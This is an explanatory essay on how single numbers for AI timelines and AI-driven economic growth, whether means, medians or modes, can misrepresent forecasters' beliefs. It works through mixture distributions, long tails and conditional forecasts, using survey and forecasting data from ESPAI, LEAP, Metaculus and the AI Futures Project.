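# Why a single date or probability for advanced AI can describe a future nobody expects

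## What does a single number say about an uncertain future?

A forecast of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is an estimate of when machines will match or exceed people at most kinds of work, or of what will then happen to economies, jobs and human safety. Research groups, survey teams and forecasting websites publish many of these forecasts, but the public usually sees one figure from each, such as a year, a growth rate or a percentage chance of catastrophe. Such a figure is a point estimate, a single number used to summarize an uncertain belief.

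In 2026 the AI risk researcher Malcolm Murray gave an example of how a single number can mislead. Suppose that annual economic growth in the United States will either stay near 2% or jump to 15%. The average forecast is then about 8%. It is 8.5% at even odds, and 8.0% if a forecaster gives the higher growth rate a 46% chance. But growth would not be near 8% in either case, so anyone who prepares for 8% growth is preparing for an economy that the forecaster does not expect.

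Murray makes the same claim about the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a skilled person. If beliefs are split between AGI arriving soon and arriving much later, the median can fall in the years between, when hardly anyone expects it. This holds only if beliefs about AI are actually split this way, which is an empirical question.

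### Who publishes the numbers

Much of the public discussion draws on four sources. One is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which the research group AI Impacts collects forecasts from people who have published in leading AI venues. The group's *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) documents the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Almost all the questions repeat those of 2016 and 2022, so readers can compare answers across years.

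The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is newer and runs surveys more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, from April and May 2026.

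Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and make forecasts. It combines these into a community forecast that changes as people revise their views. The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. Its members run a simulation model of AI progress, then use their judgment to adjust the output and publish their personal forecasts.

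### From a belief to a number

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible date or value. For example, the LEAP panel forecast how large AI's impact will be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On that scale, credit cards are a Level 7 technology, electricity is Level 8, agriculture is Level 9 and the rise of humans is Level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts on average gave 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, which leaves 30% for all lower levels.

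The mode is the most likely value, here Level 8. The mean is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. Among experts who answered both the first and the eighth wave, the mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Experts put only about a third of their probability on Level 8, but a mean of 8.06 is easy to misread as near-certainty about that level.

Dates are continuous, so a forecast over them is naturally described by a density, the probability per year at each point on the calendar. In a 2026 snapshot of Metaculus, the forecast for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. An older snapshot of the same question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), labels the ends of the range as the lower 25% and upper 75% points. So a quarter of the probability falls in the two years and seven months before the median,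 an average density of about 9.5% a year, and another quarter falls in the six years after it, at about 4% a year.

The cumulative curve is the running total of the density. It gives the chance that the system has arrived by each date: 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030, and 75% by October 2036. The curve is steep where the density is high, so a flat stretch between two steep ones indicates a bimodal belief, with two peaks of probability separated by a region of low probability.

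Each of those three dates is a quantile, the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. The median is the 50% quantile. An 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, so a forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2060 has an 80% interval of 2028 to 2060. The Metaculus brackets are narrower and hold only the middle half of the probability.

*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* explains why forecasters rarely publish a mean date. If a forecaster puts any probability on AGI never arriving, the mean is infinite or undefined, because "never" has no year to include in the average. A conditional mean avoids this problem by averaging only over the futures in which AGI arrives. The median is still a definite date as long as "never" has less than half the probability. According to the note, most people who speak of a "two-year timeline"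 probably mean the median, though some mean the mode, which tends to be earlier.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) distinguishes the modal year, which is the most likely single year for a milestone, from the median arrival date, by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having happened. It also includes a third figure that looks much like a median, the arrival date with median parameters, which the modelers get by setting every input to its median and running the model once.

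Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the "automated coder", an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI now makes programmers 2 times as fast, that the speedup's excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to a speedup of 20 times. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This result is a point estimate built from other point estimates. To get a distribution, a modeler would repeatedly draw the inputs at random from their plausible ranges and record the resulting dates. The median of those dates can differ noticeably from the date that the median inputs give.

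The same August 2026 forecast is a mixture, meaning a weighted combination of the distributions that would hold in different possible worlds. The AI Futures Project has three methods for estimating when the automated coder will arrive, based on programming speedup, company revenue and the length of the tasks that AI can finish. Each author chooses how much weight to give each method, and the model combines the three results using those weights. The methods happened to give similar dates, so combining them did little to widen the forecast. In Murray's growth example, the possible worlds have very different growth rates, so the mixture has one cluster of probability around 2% and another around 15%.

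### What the forecast assumes

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) contrasts an ordinary question, whether the Democrats will win the next election, with a conditional one, how a Democratic win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. A conditional forecast assumes that some scenario holds, while an unconditional forecast averages over all scenarios.

The difference can move a date by years. In the eighth LEAP wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Supposing that this happens, experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is a fair summary only with the supposition attached. Multiplying through by 80% gives rough unconditional figures of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median then falls around 2057,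 if the probability between 2050 and 2065 is evenly spread. (The figures are rough because each is a median across experts, and medians of separate answers need not multiply exactly.)

Forecasters do not always state the condition clearly. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its earlier forecasts had been unclear. Its supplementary materials implied an allowance for non-technical delays such as government intervention, while some of the authors explicitly assumed there would be none. Its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Someone who thinks a slowdown is likely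 could accept that forecast and still expect such AI to arrive later.

### Dates, quantities and yes-or-no events

An "estimate" can be a date, a quantity, or the probability of a yes-or-no event, and the 2026 Metaculus snapshot includes all three. It gives November 2030 for the arrival of general AI, 7.41% a year for world economic growth five years after AGI, and 1% for human extinction five years after AGI.

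A single date summarizes a whole probability distribution, and part of that probability may belong to no date, because the event may never happen. A growth forecast also summarizes a distribution, but the economy will certainly grow at some rate, so people can and do use the mean. The middle half of the Metaculus growth forecast runs from 3.38% to 11.6%. The figure and this range fit a belief with a single peak near 7%, but they also fit one with a cluster near 3%, another near 12% and little in between, and nobody could tell which from the numbers alone. The figure is also conditional on AGI having already arrived, and it comes from only 35 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for the date.

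A yes-or-no event has two outcomes, so a single probability gives the whole distribution. A 1% chance of extinction means a 99% chance that it doesn't happen. The 1% is not itself a possible outcome, as 2030 or 7% could be in a forecast of a date or a percentage, because people will either be extinct or not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a question of this type, on the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population.

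Forecasting when general AI will arrive requires a curve that gives the probability of arrival by each date. Setting a deadline turns this into a yes-or-no question, and the forecast becomes one point on the curve. For example, the Metaculus community puts the probability of arrival before March 2028 at about 25%.

### Milestones with similar names

Two unconditional medians may still concern different events. ESPAI alone has two milestones for full automation. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that machines could take over every occupation. In 2023, the survey's respondents put the two milestones almost seventy years apart, even though they sound like nearly the same achievement.

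| Source | Milestone | What has to happen | Published figure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | HLMI | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
| ESPAI, 2023 | FAOL | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 | Science continues undisrupted |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI | A commercial system beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 50% by 2050 | Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
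| Metaculus, 2026 | General AI | A system meets the question's own list of tests | 50% by November 2030 | None |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

Transformative AI is another kind of milestone, because it is usually defined by its effects on the world, which leaves open what the machine can do. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports forecasts that superforecasters made in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. They gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, and could count it as having arrived if cheap AI fully substituted for human labor or brought about an equally profound change. They gave transformative AI, which required world output to exceed its previous annual peak by more than 15%, a 3.8% chance by then. Since the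 same people were forecasting for the same year, the definition alone made a more than threefold difference. Both forecasts are old for this field, but the effect of the wording does not depend on their being current.

A reader who sees 2030 from one source and 2050 from another cannot tell from the dates alone how far the forecasters disagree. Part of the gap may exist because the forecasts use different milestones or assume different conditions, and only the rest reflects a difference of opinion about AI.

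Once a forecast circulates, people tend to drop the probability attached to it. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), a critical reply to the November update, quotes the 35–65% range accurately but then condenses it to "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." Even at the top of that range, there is a 35% chance that 2027 ends without such a system. Lifland and colleagues had described how their belief was divided, whereas the summary describes an event. Murray's complaint about the 8% growth forecast concerns the same step. The claim to test is therefore that a point estimate misleads when someone reads it as a description of what will happen.

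## When does the mean, the median or the most likely year fall where little is expected?

Murray's growth example allows each possible economy exactly one growth rate. A forecaster would normally be unsure about the rate within each world as well, and so would hold one curve for slow growth and another for fast growth. The complete belief is a mixture of the two:

f(x) = w·f₁(x) + (1 − w)·f₂(x)

In this formula, f₁ is the density of growth rates if the economy carries on much as before, f₂ is the density if AI transforms it, and w is the probability of the first case. The overall density at any growth rate x is a weighted average of f₁(x) and f₂(x).

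Suppose f₁ is a normal distribution, or bell curve, centered at 2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of its center, so slow growth would nearly always fall between 1% and 3%. Let f₂ be a normal distribution centered at 15% with a standard deviation of 3 points, which puts fast growth mostly between 9% and 21%. These standard deviations are only illustrative. The forecaster gives the slow world a weight of 0.54 and the fast world 0.46.

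The mean is 0.54 × 2 + 0.46 × 15 = 7.98%, or about 8%. This is twelve standard deviations above the center of the slow curve, so the slow world adds practically nothing to the chance of growth near 8%. In the fast world, growth would fall between 7% and 9% about 1.9% of the time. That world has a probability of 0.46, so the overall chance is about 0.9%. The forecaster's mean is therefore 8%, but the forecast gives less than a 1% chance of growth within one point of it.

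Publishing a standard deviation next to the mean would not help much. The standard deviation of the whole mixture is 6.8 points. A reader who pictured a single bell curve with that mean and spread would infer a 12% chance of growth within a point of 8% and a 12% chance that the economy shrinks. The forecaster actually gives a shrinking economy less than 1 chance in 50,000.

The median, by contrast, is 2.7%, near the top of the slow-growth range. The slow world holds 54% of the probability, so the running total reaches 50% before the fast world adds anything noticeable. Growth has a 38% chance of being within one percentage point of the median, so the median falls where much of the probability lies. But it doesn't show the 46% chance of growth around 15%.

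If the weights are swapped, so that fast growth has 54%, the mean rises only from 8.0% to 9.0%, but the median jumps from 2.7% to 10.7%. The slow world then supplies only 46% of the probability, so the other 4 points needed to reach 50% come from the bottom end of the fast world.

| Weight on slow growth | Mean | Chance of growth within one point of the mean | Median | Chance of growth within one point of the median | Mode |
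|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 8.0% | 0.9% | 2.7% | 38% | 2% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 2% | 2% |
| 46% | 9.0% | 2.1% | 10.7% | 5% | 2% |

The forecaster gives only about a 1% chance to growth between 3.5% and 9%. At even odds the median falls in that range, but only if the weight on slow growth is between about 49% and 50%, whereas the mean falls there for any weight from 46% to 88%.

The same reasoning narrows Murray's claim about AGI dates. The median falls in the gap between two peaks only if the cumulative curve is flat at 50%. If the early peak holds 30% or 70% of the probability, the median is inside one peak and gives no indication of the other. A median in the gap is still possible, since someone torn between two views may well give them equal weight. But their median would be very unstable, because a small piece of news could move it from one side of the gap to the other.

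The mode is 2% in every row of the table, even the last, where fast growth is more likely than slow growth. The slow curve is one-sixth as wide as the fast one, so for the same total probability it is six times as tall. The mode would move to 15% only if fast growth had a weight above 6/7, or about 86%. The most likely value can therefore belong to the less likely world, because growth in that world can be predicted more precisely.

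### How far apart the two worlds have to be

In the growth example, the two centers are 13 points apart, far more than the spread around either one. Many mixtures have no low-probability gap between their centers. Textbooks often use adult height as an example of a two-peaked distribution, with men supposedly making one peak and women the other. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins checked this in *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (2002), using American survey data for people in their twenties. Men averaged 69.3 inches with a standard deviation of 2.92, and women 64.1 inches with a standard deviation of 2.75. An equal mix of two normal curves with these values has only one peak.

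When two normal curves have equal weights and the same standard deviation, their mixture has two peaks if the centers are more than two standard deviations apart and one peak otherwise, a result that Schilling and colleagues trace back to 1904. Their proof uses the fact that a normal curve bends downward, like a dome, within one standard deviation of its center and upward, like the side of a bowl, farther out. If the centers are more than two standard deviations apart, the midpoint between them is more than one standard deviation from each. Both curves bend upward there, so their average does too, and the midpoint is the bottom of a dip. If the centers are closer than that, both curves bend downward at the midpoint, which is then the top of a single peak.

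*How flat is a normal mixture on top?* (2022) describes the mixture as "remarkably flat on top" when the centers are exactly two standard deviations apart. Between the centers, the density stays within 7% of its maximum. If a forecaster is split evenly between a view centered on 2030 and another centered on 2040, each with a standard deviation of five years, the mean, median and mode are all 2035. Neither view is centered on 2035, but no other year is more likely, so in this case the compromise date is a reasonable summary of where the probability is.

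As the spread narrows, the density at 2035 gradually falls relative to the peaks. It is about half the height of either peak when the standard deviations are three years, and less than a tenth when they are two. For the forecaster to hardly expect the middle date, the peaks must therefore be much further apart, relative to the spread, than the minimum needed to produce two peaks.

When the weights are unequal, the centers must be farther apart to produce two peaks, because a small peak disappears more easily into the side of a large one. For curves of equal spread, Schilling and colleagues calculate that the centers must be about 2.4 standard deviations apart in a 60/40 mixture and about 2.7 in a 70/30 mixture. When the spreads differ somewhat, a useful guide is that no choice of weights produces two peaks if the centers are much closer than the sum of the two standard deviations. The average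 heights of men and women differ by 5.2 inches, but the difference would have to be about 6.1 inches for their combined distribution to have two peaks.

So a forecaster whose curve has a single smooth peak may still have more than one kind of future in mind, and two peaks in a chart don't prove that there are two groups. Schilling and colleagues describe a 1914 photograph of 175 college students standing in rows by height. The rows form two apparent peaks, although all the students were men. In a class at the University of California at Davis, too many men reported a height of exactly six feet, probably because shorter ones had rounded up. A chart of forecast years could show similar false peaks if people favor round dates such as 2030 and 2050.

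### One peak and a long tail

A probability curve with a single peak can also be hard to summarize if it stretches much farther on one side than the other. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive usually stretch farther toward later years, because it cannot arrive before today but there is no limit on how late it can arrive.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

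Even 2028, the most likely single year, was unlikely to be right. An 80% interval that starts in 2027 implies a 10% chance that the milestone comes by the end of that year, which leaves at most 17% for 2028. Kokotajlo thought the milestone was much more likely to come after 2028 than by the end of it.

Ord also divides the forecast by US presidential term. The current term, which ends in January 2029, had 28% of the probability, the next had 35%, the one after that had 13%, and all later terms had the remaining 24%. That averages nearly 9% a year during the next term and just over 3% a year during the following one. The AI Futures Project dates the median more exactly, to December 2030, which is partway down the slope from the peak. The forecast has no gap for the median to fall into, but the peak is the only visible feature on the graph and, as Ord points out, nothing marks the median as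 special.

Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April the median for the automated coder, an easier milestone, had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. The early-2026 curve is therefore out of date as a forecast, but the long right tail reappears in the August forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published for the automated coder:

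| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | From 10% to 50% | From 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 10 months | 2 years 5 months |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 2 years | 21 years |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 2 years 7 months | 40 years 9 months |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are a little over two years apart, but their 90% dates are more than forty years apart. Comparing only the medians would miss most of their disagreement, which is about what happens if the automated coder does not arrive soon.

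Part of the tail comes from doubts about the model. Lifland and colleagues report that Brendan Halstead's results from the model were a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. The lower 2035 figure raises the chance of a later arrival from a little over 10% to 20%. Lifland also allows for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data, both of which would make the date later.

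A median may not reflect such adjustments. In December 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution in both directions, giving more probability to dramatic events within a year and to a delay of decades.

The mean responds strongly to the tail. Moving a tenth of the probability from 2070 to 2100 delays the mean by three years and leaves the median unchanged. The published dates in Lifland's August forecast are enough to set a lower limit on its mean. If all the probability in each part of the distribution fell on the earliest date that part allows, the mean would still be in the second half of 2032, more than two and a half years after the median. The true mean must be later, perhaps by a lot, because 40% of the probability lies between 2030 and 2070 and another 10% beyond that. The mean of a distribution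 like this falls in the thin part of the tail, so it may be useful for calculating an average cost of waiting, but it is a poor guide to when advanced AI is likely to arrive.

### Events that may never happen

The most extreme tail is the possibility that AGI never arrives. Even a one-in-a-million chance of this makes the mean date infinite or undefined, for the reason given in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* The mean can be infinite even if AGI is certain to arrive eventually. Suppose the chance that AGI has still not arrived after n years is 10/(10 + n). The median wait is ten years, the chance of waiting more than ninety years is 10%, and the chance of waiting forever is zero. But the probability of very long waits falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite. A mean conditional on AGI arriving could therefore be infinite too.

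The median moves later as q, the probability that advanced AI never arrives, rises. Half of all the probability must lie before the median, so the distribution conditional on arrival must reach 1/(2(1 − q)) by that date. If q is 20%, the unconditional median is the 62.5% quantile of the conditional distribution.

This is why the experts in the eighth LEAP wave, with their 80% chance of agreement before 2100, have an unconditional median near 2057 and only about a 40% chance by 2050. The 62.5% quantile is halfway between their conditional median of 2050 and their upper quartile of 2065. The true figure may be slightly earlier than 2057, since probability probably thins out over those fifteen years. (Superforecasters also gave 80%, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, with a conditional median of 2047.)

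How much the condition matters depends on the chance that the event happens at all. Keep the experts' conditional dates and change only that chance:

| Chance that panelists agree before 2100 | Median year without the condition |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2050 |
| 90% | about 2053 |
| 80% | about 2057 |
| 70% | about 2063 |
| 50% or less | none before 2100, or only at the very end |

Near the bottom of the table, the median behaves as it did in the growth example. At a 51% chance of agreement, the unconditional median is the 98% quantile of the conditional distribution, far out in the tail. At 49%, there is no median date before 2100. "Never", or "not this century", acts as a second world in the mixture, and none of its probability falls on a date before 2100.

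As the chance of agreement falls, an interval loses its upper end before the median disappears. If an expert sees only an 80% chance that agreement comes before 2100, the unconditional 90% quantile cannot be earlier than 2100. The expert can therefore have a median in the 2050s and an 80% interval that doesn't end this century. Conditional on agreement before 2100, the quartiles are 2039 and 2065, which makes the same belief look much more precise.

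The missing 20% includes worlds in which panelists agree in 2110, so it is not a 20% chance of "never". Similarly, Kokotajlo's December 2025 estimate, as the AI Futures Project records it, left about a 6% chance of still having no AGI in 2050, which covers both late arrival and no arrival. Neither figure is enough to tell whether the forecaster's mean date is finite.

Multiplying the medians of separate answers, as the 40% figure does, can give a result far from the median panelist's overall estimate. For example, three panelists might put the chance that agreement comes before 2100 at 90%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 20%, 50% and 90% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' unconditional chances for 2050 are 18%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. The error shrinks if the panelists who think AGI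 more likely also expect it sooner, and vanishes if the two orderings match exactly. That pattern seems more natural than the one in the example, so 40% is probably not far off, but confirming this would require the individual answers.

The event itself is agreement among panelists. They could be slow to recognize a qualifying system or disagree about whether it meets the definition, so they may not agree until some time after the technology exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a more serious problem with an earlier LEAP question. That question asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid" to describe AI progress, and readers took the answers as probabilities that progress would be rapid.

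A forecast of the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" can differ from the probability of rapid progress, even for a perfectly consistent forecaster. Suppose the forecaster gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it by mistake if it does not. The forecaster's mean for the share is then 30% and the median is 10%, while the probability of rapid progress is 25%. The forecaster expects a share near either 10% or 90%, and does not expect to see the mean of 30%. The LEAP team corrected the wording in its document but maintained that the issue did not affect its major findings. The eighth-wave question avoids this problem by asking for the probability of a majority, which either forms or does not.

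### Running a model on median inputs

Even when there is no gap and no chance of "never", a modeler can produce a misleading date by setting every input to its median and treating the result as the median date.

Take a project with two steps, one after the other, each with a median duration of three years. Assume that the steps are independent and that each has an exponential waiting time, which means that the chance of finishing in the next month is the same however long the work has already taken. Running the model on median inputs gives 3 + 3 = 6 years. The actual chance that both steps are finished after t years is

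1 − e^(−λt)(1 + λt), where λ = ln 2 / 3 ≈ 0.231 per year

After six years this is only 40%. It reaches 50% after about 7.3 years, which is the true median.

This happens because each duration has a long tail. A step can save at most three years compared with its median, but it can overrun by ten or twenty. Two steps give two chances of a serious overrun, and a quick finish on one often cannot make up for a serious overrun on the other. Means, however, always add, so each step has a mean of about 4.3 years and the total has a mean of about 8.7. The error from adding medians grows with the number of steps. Ten such steps have a median total of about 42 years, but adding their medians gives 30.

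Median inputs can also give a date that is too late. If the two steps are instead alternative routes to the same goal, and only one needs to succeed, median inputs give three years, but the true median is one and a half because either route might succeed early. These mismatches arise when several uncertain inputs interact. In a model with only one uncertain input, the median input does give the median date, provided that raising the input always moves the date in the same direction.

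These distinctions account for the three statistics that the AI Futures Project reports for its timelines. In the two-step example they come out as follows, with the mean for comparison:

| Statistic | Result for the two-step project |
|---|---|
| Modal date | 4.3 years |
| Date with median parameters | 6 years |
| Median arrival date | 7.3 years |
| Mean arrival date | 8.7 years |

All four describe the same belief about the same project. If a forecaster published the first figure this year and the third next year, the forecast would seem to have slipped by three years, even though the forecaster hadn't changed their mind. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) met with something like this. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. After the AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of December,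 several newspapers still compared the old mode with newer figures of other kinds.

The AI Futures Project runs its model many times with randomly drawn inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, and takes the median arrival date from those runs. It notes that the date the model gives when its parameters are set to their medians has no equivalent in its members' final personal forecasts, because those forecasts include judgments beyond the model that have no parameters to set.

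The gap between the median date and the date given by median parameters depends on the model. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used a simple extrapolation of AI systems' "research taste" (their skill at choosing which experiments to run) to forecast when AI could replace all the human researchers at an AI company. They got July or September 2027, depending on whether they accounted for uncertainty in the parameters. This two-month difference is small compared with the other uncertainties in such a forecast.

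Using median inputs matters more when one input decides which of several scenarios the model follows. The model behind *AI 2027* extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. The AI Futures Project reports that, with all parameters at their medians, the model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if each doubling of task length comes faster than the last, and in September 2028 if the doublings come at a steady pace. A run on median inputs has to follow one of these branches, so its result leaves out whatever probability the forecaster gives to the other.

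An input that varies smoothly can have the same effect if its range includes a threshold. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has an input, b, that applies once AI does all of the AI research and only its research taste is improving. It is the ratio of the time AI takes to double its speedup of that research to the time the previous doubling took. Each doubling takes less time than the last if b is below 1, so progress accelerates, and more time if b is above 1. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 3.2 years with b = 0.7 and 26 years with b = 1.2.

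With Lifland's median parameters, b is 1.2, so a median run shows no acceleration from research taste alone. But b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. The uncertainty about b could have a single peak near 1 and still lead to two very different kinds of future. Growth in computing power, among other parts of the model, reduces this contrast because it continues to drive progress when research taste does not. The project describes the results as less "binary" than those of its earlier model, with less probability on very fast and very slow outcomes. Whether a forecast has two peaks can therefore depend on what the modeler includes, even when the uncertainty about each input has only one.

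## Do people's beliefs about AI really have two peaks?

A simulation can produce two peaks that nobody put into it, but Murray's argument is about what people believe. A chart of people's forecasts could have two peaks either because one person is torn between an early date and a late one, or because a group contains two camps, each fairly sure of its own date.

Averaging forecasts hides whether each person's beliefs have two peaks or the group is split between people whose beliefs each have one. Suppose two forecasters each give AGI a 50% chance of arriving around 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving around 2060. In another pair, one forecaster is sure it will arrive around 2030 and the other is sure it will arrive around 2060. Averaging the probabilities gives the same two-peaked curve for both pairs. In the first pair, each person's median could fall between the peaks, at a date they think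 is unlikely. In the second, each person's median describes their view well, and only the group's median is misleading.

### Camps among AI researchers

The best evidence of camps comes from ESPAI. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 answers, including those on the full automation of labor (FAOL). Half the researchers had given probabilities for three set years, and the other half had given years for three set probabilities. Adamczewski fitted a continuous cumulative curve to each person's three answers, which gives a probability for any year.

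For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of researchers give full automation of labour (FAOL) a very low probability and a minority give it a high one. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form two large clusters, one near 0 and one near 1. Adamczewski calls opinion for those years "extremely polarised". Answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey's other milestone for full automation, did not split as strongly for any year.

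Two schools of thought about FAOL could produce these two clusters of probabilities, but so could dates that are spread evenly. If researchers' median dates were spread evenly from 2040 to 2140, and each researcher's forecast had a standard deviation of five years, about 87% of them would give a probability below 10% or above 90% that FAOL arrives by 2090. Most of their median dates would be well before or well after that year. Opinions about a deadline polarize whenever each person's uncertainty about the date is much smaller than the disagreement between people.

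The raw answers fit this explanation. These are the figures from the researchers who gave dates, in years from the survey:

| Milestone | Median answer for a 10% chance | Median answer for a 90% chance | Middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 years | 50 years | 7 to 50 years |
| FAOL | 40 years | 100 years | 20 to 200 years |

For HLMI, the typical 90% date is ten times as far away as the typical 10% date, and researchers disagree with one another by a factor of about seven. For FAOL, the typical person's 90% date is only two and a half times as far away as their 10% date, while researchers disagree by a factor of ten. The FAOL answers should therefore pile up at the extremes even if researchers' dates formed a single broad spread.

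Some of the apparent split in opinion also comes from the survey's wording, because it asked some researchers for probabilities and others for dates. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance of FAOL by 2073 was 10%, and only about 15% gave a chance above 60%. Few of them can be in the cluster that is nearly certain of FAOL by 2080, so that cluster must consist mainly of researchers who gave dates.

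The disagreement is still real, because people gave opposing answers to the same question. Of the researchers who gave dates, at least 15% expected a 90% chance of FAOL by 2058, and at least 15% did not expect even a 10% chance until 2123 or later. The sizes of the two clusters are less certain. Nobody gave a probability for 2080 or 2100 directly, and the type of curve that earlier analyses of the survey used can exaggerate extreme views. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a researcher gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%.

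*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) covers 339 experts and measures how much of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in their forecasts comes from disagreement. Across the questions that let experts express their uncertainty, 51% of the variance came from differences between experts and 49% from individual experts' uncertainty. Someone who consulted one expert at random would therefore miss about half of the variance.

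These shares do not show whether the experts form camps. Answers spread evenly between 0% and 100% have the same variance as answers from two equal camps at 21% and 79%. One LEAP question asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. (These are seven famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of them in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*) A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, a quarter gave more than 81%, and the median was 60%. The experts disagreed widely, but evenly spread answers would have similar quartiles of 25%, 50% and 75%.

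On another question, a quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Here too, we would need a chart of all the answers to tell whether the experts formed two camps or held a continuous range of opinions.

### The curves that individuals publish

Few people publish a full probability curve for advanced AI, but those who do tend to draw the same shape. Ord's essay for Forethought collects several examples. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. All three curves rise to a single early peak, followed by a long tail to the right. The medians differed greatly, but the curves overlapped a good deal.

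The Metaculus community forecast also has this shape, as does an illustrative curve by Ben Todd of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reproduced Todd's curve as a fair picture of his own uncertainty. Ord's personal forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

Public debate makes opinion look more divided than this. People usually talk about "short timelines" and "long timelines" as rival positions. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI equivalent to a country of highly intelligent people "almost certainly no later than 2030", whereas Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. But Ord points out that two people with the same curve could sound just as far apart if they stressed different things about it. Ord's own curve, for example, supports saying both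 that there is a fair chance of a transformed world within a few years and that ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three.

The agreement in shape is suggestive, but it comes from a few people who chose to publish and who read one another's work. Patel's curve is the same one as Todd's. Ord's essay also argues that everyone should have a curve of roughly this shape, so it is partly a recommendation. It still shows that the best-known forecasters on both sides of the timelines debate hold broad beliefs with one visible peak.

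### What economists expect for growth

Murray's original example was about economic growth, where the evidence is much more detailed. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people about eight hours on average.

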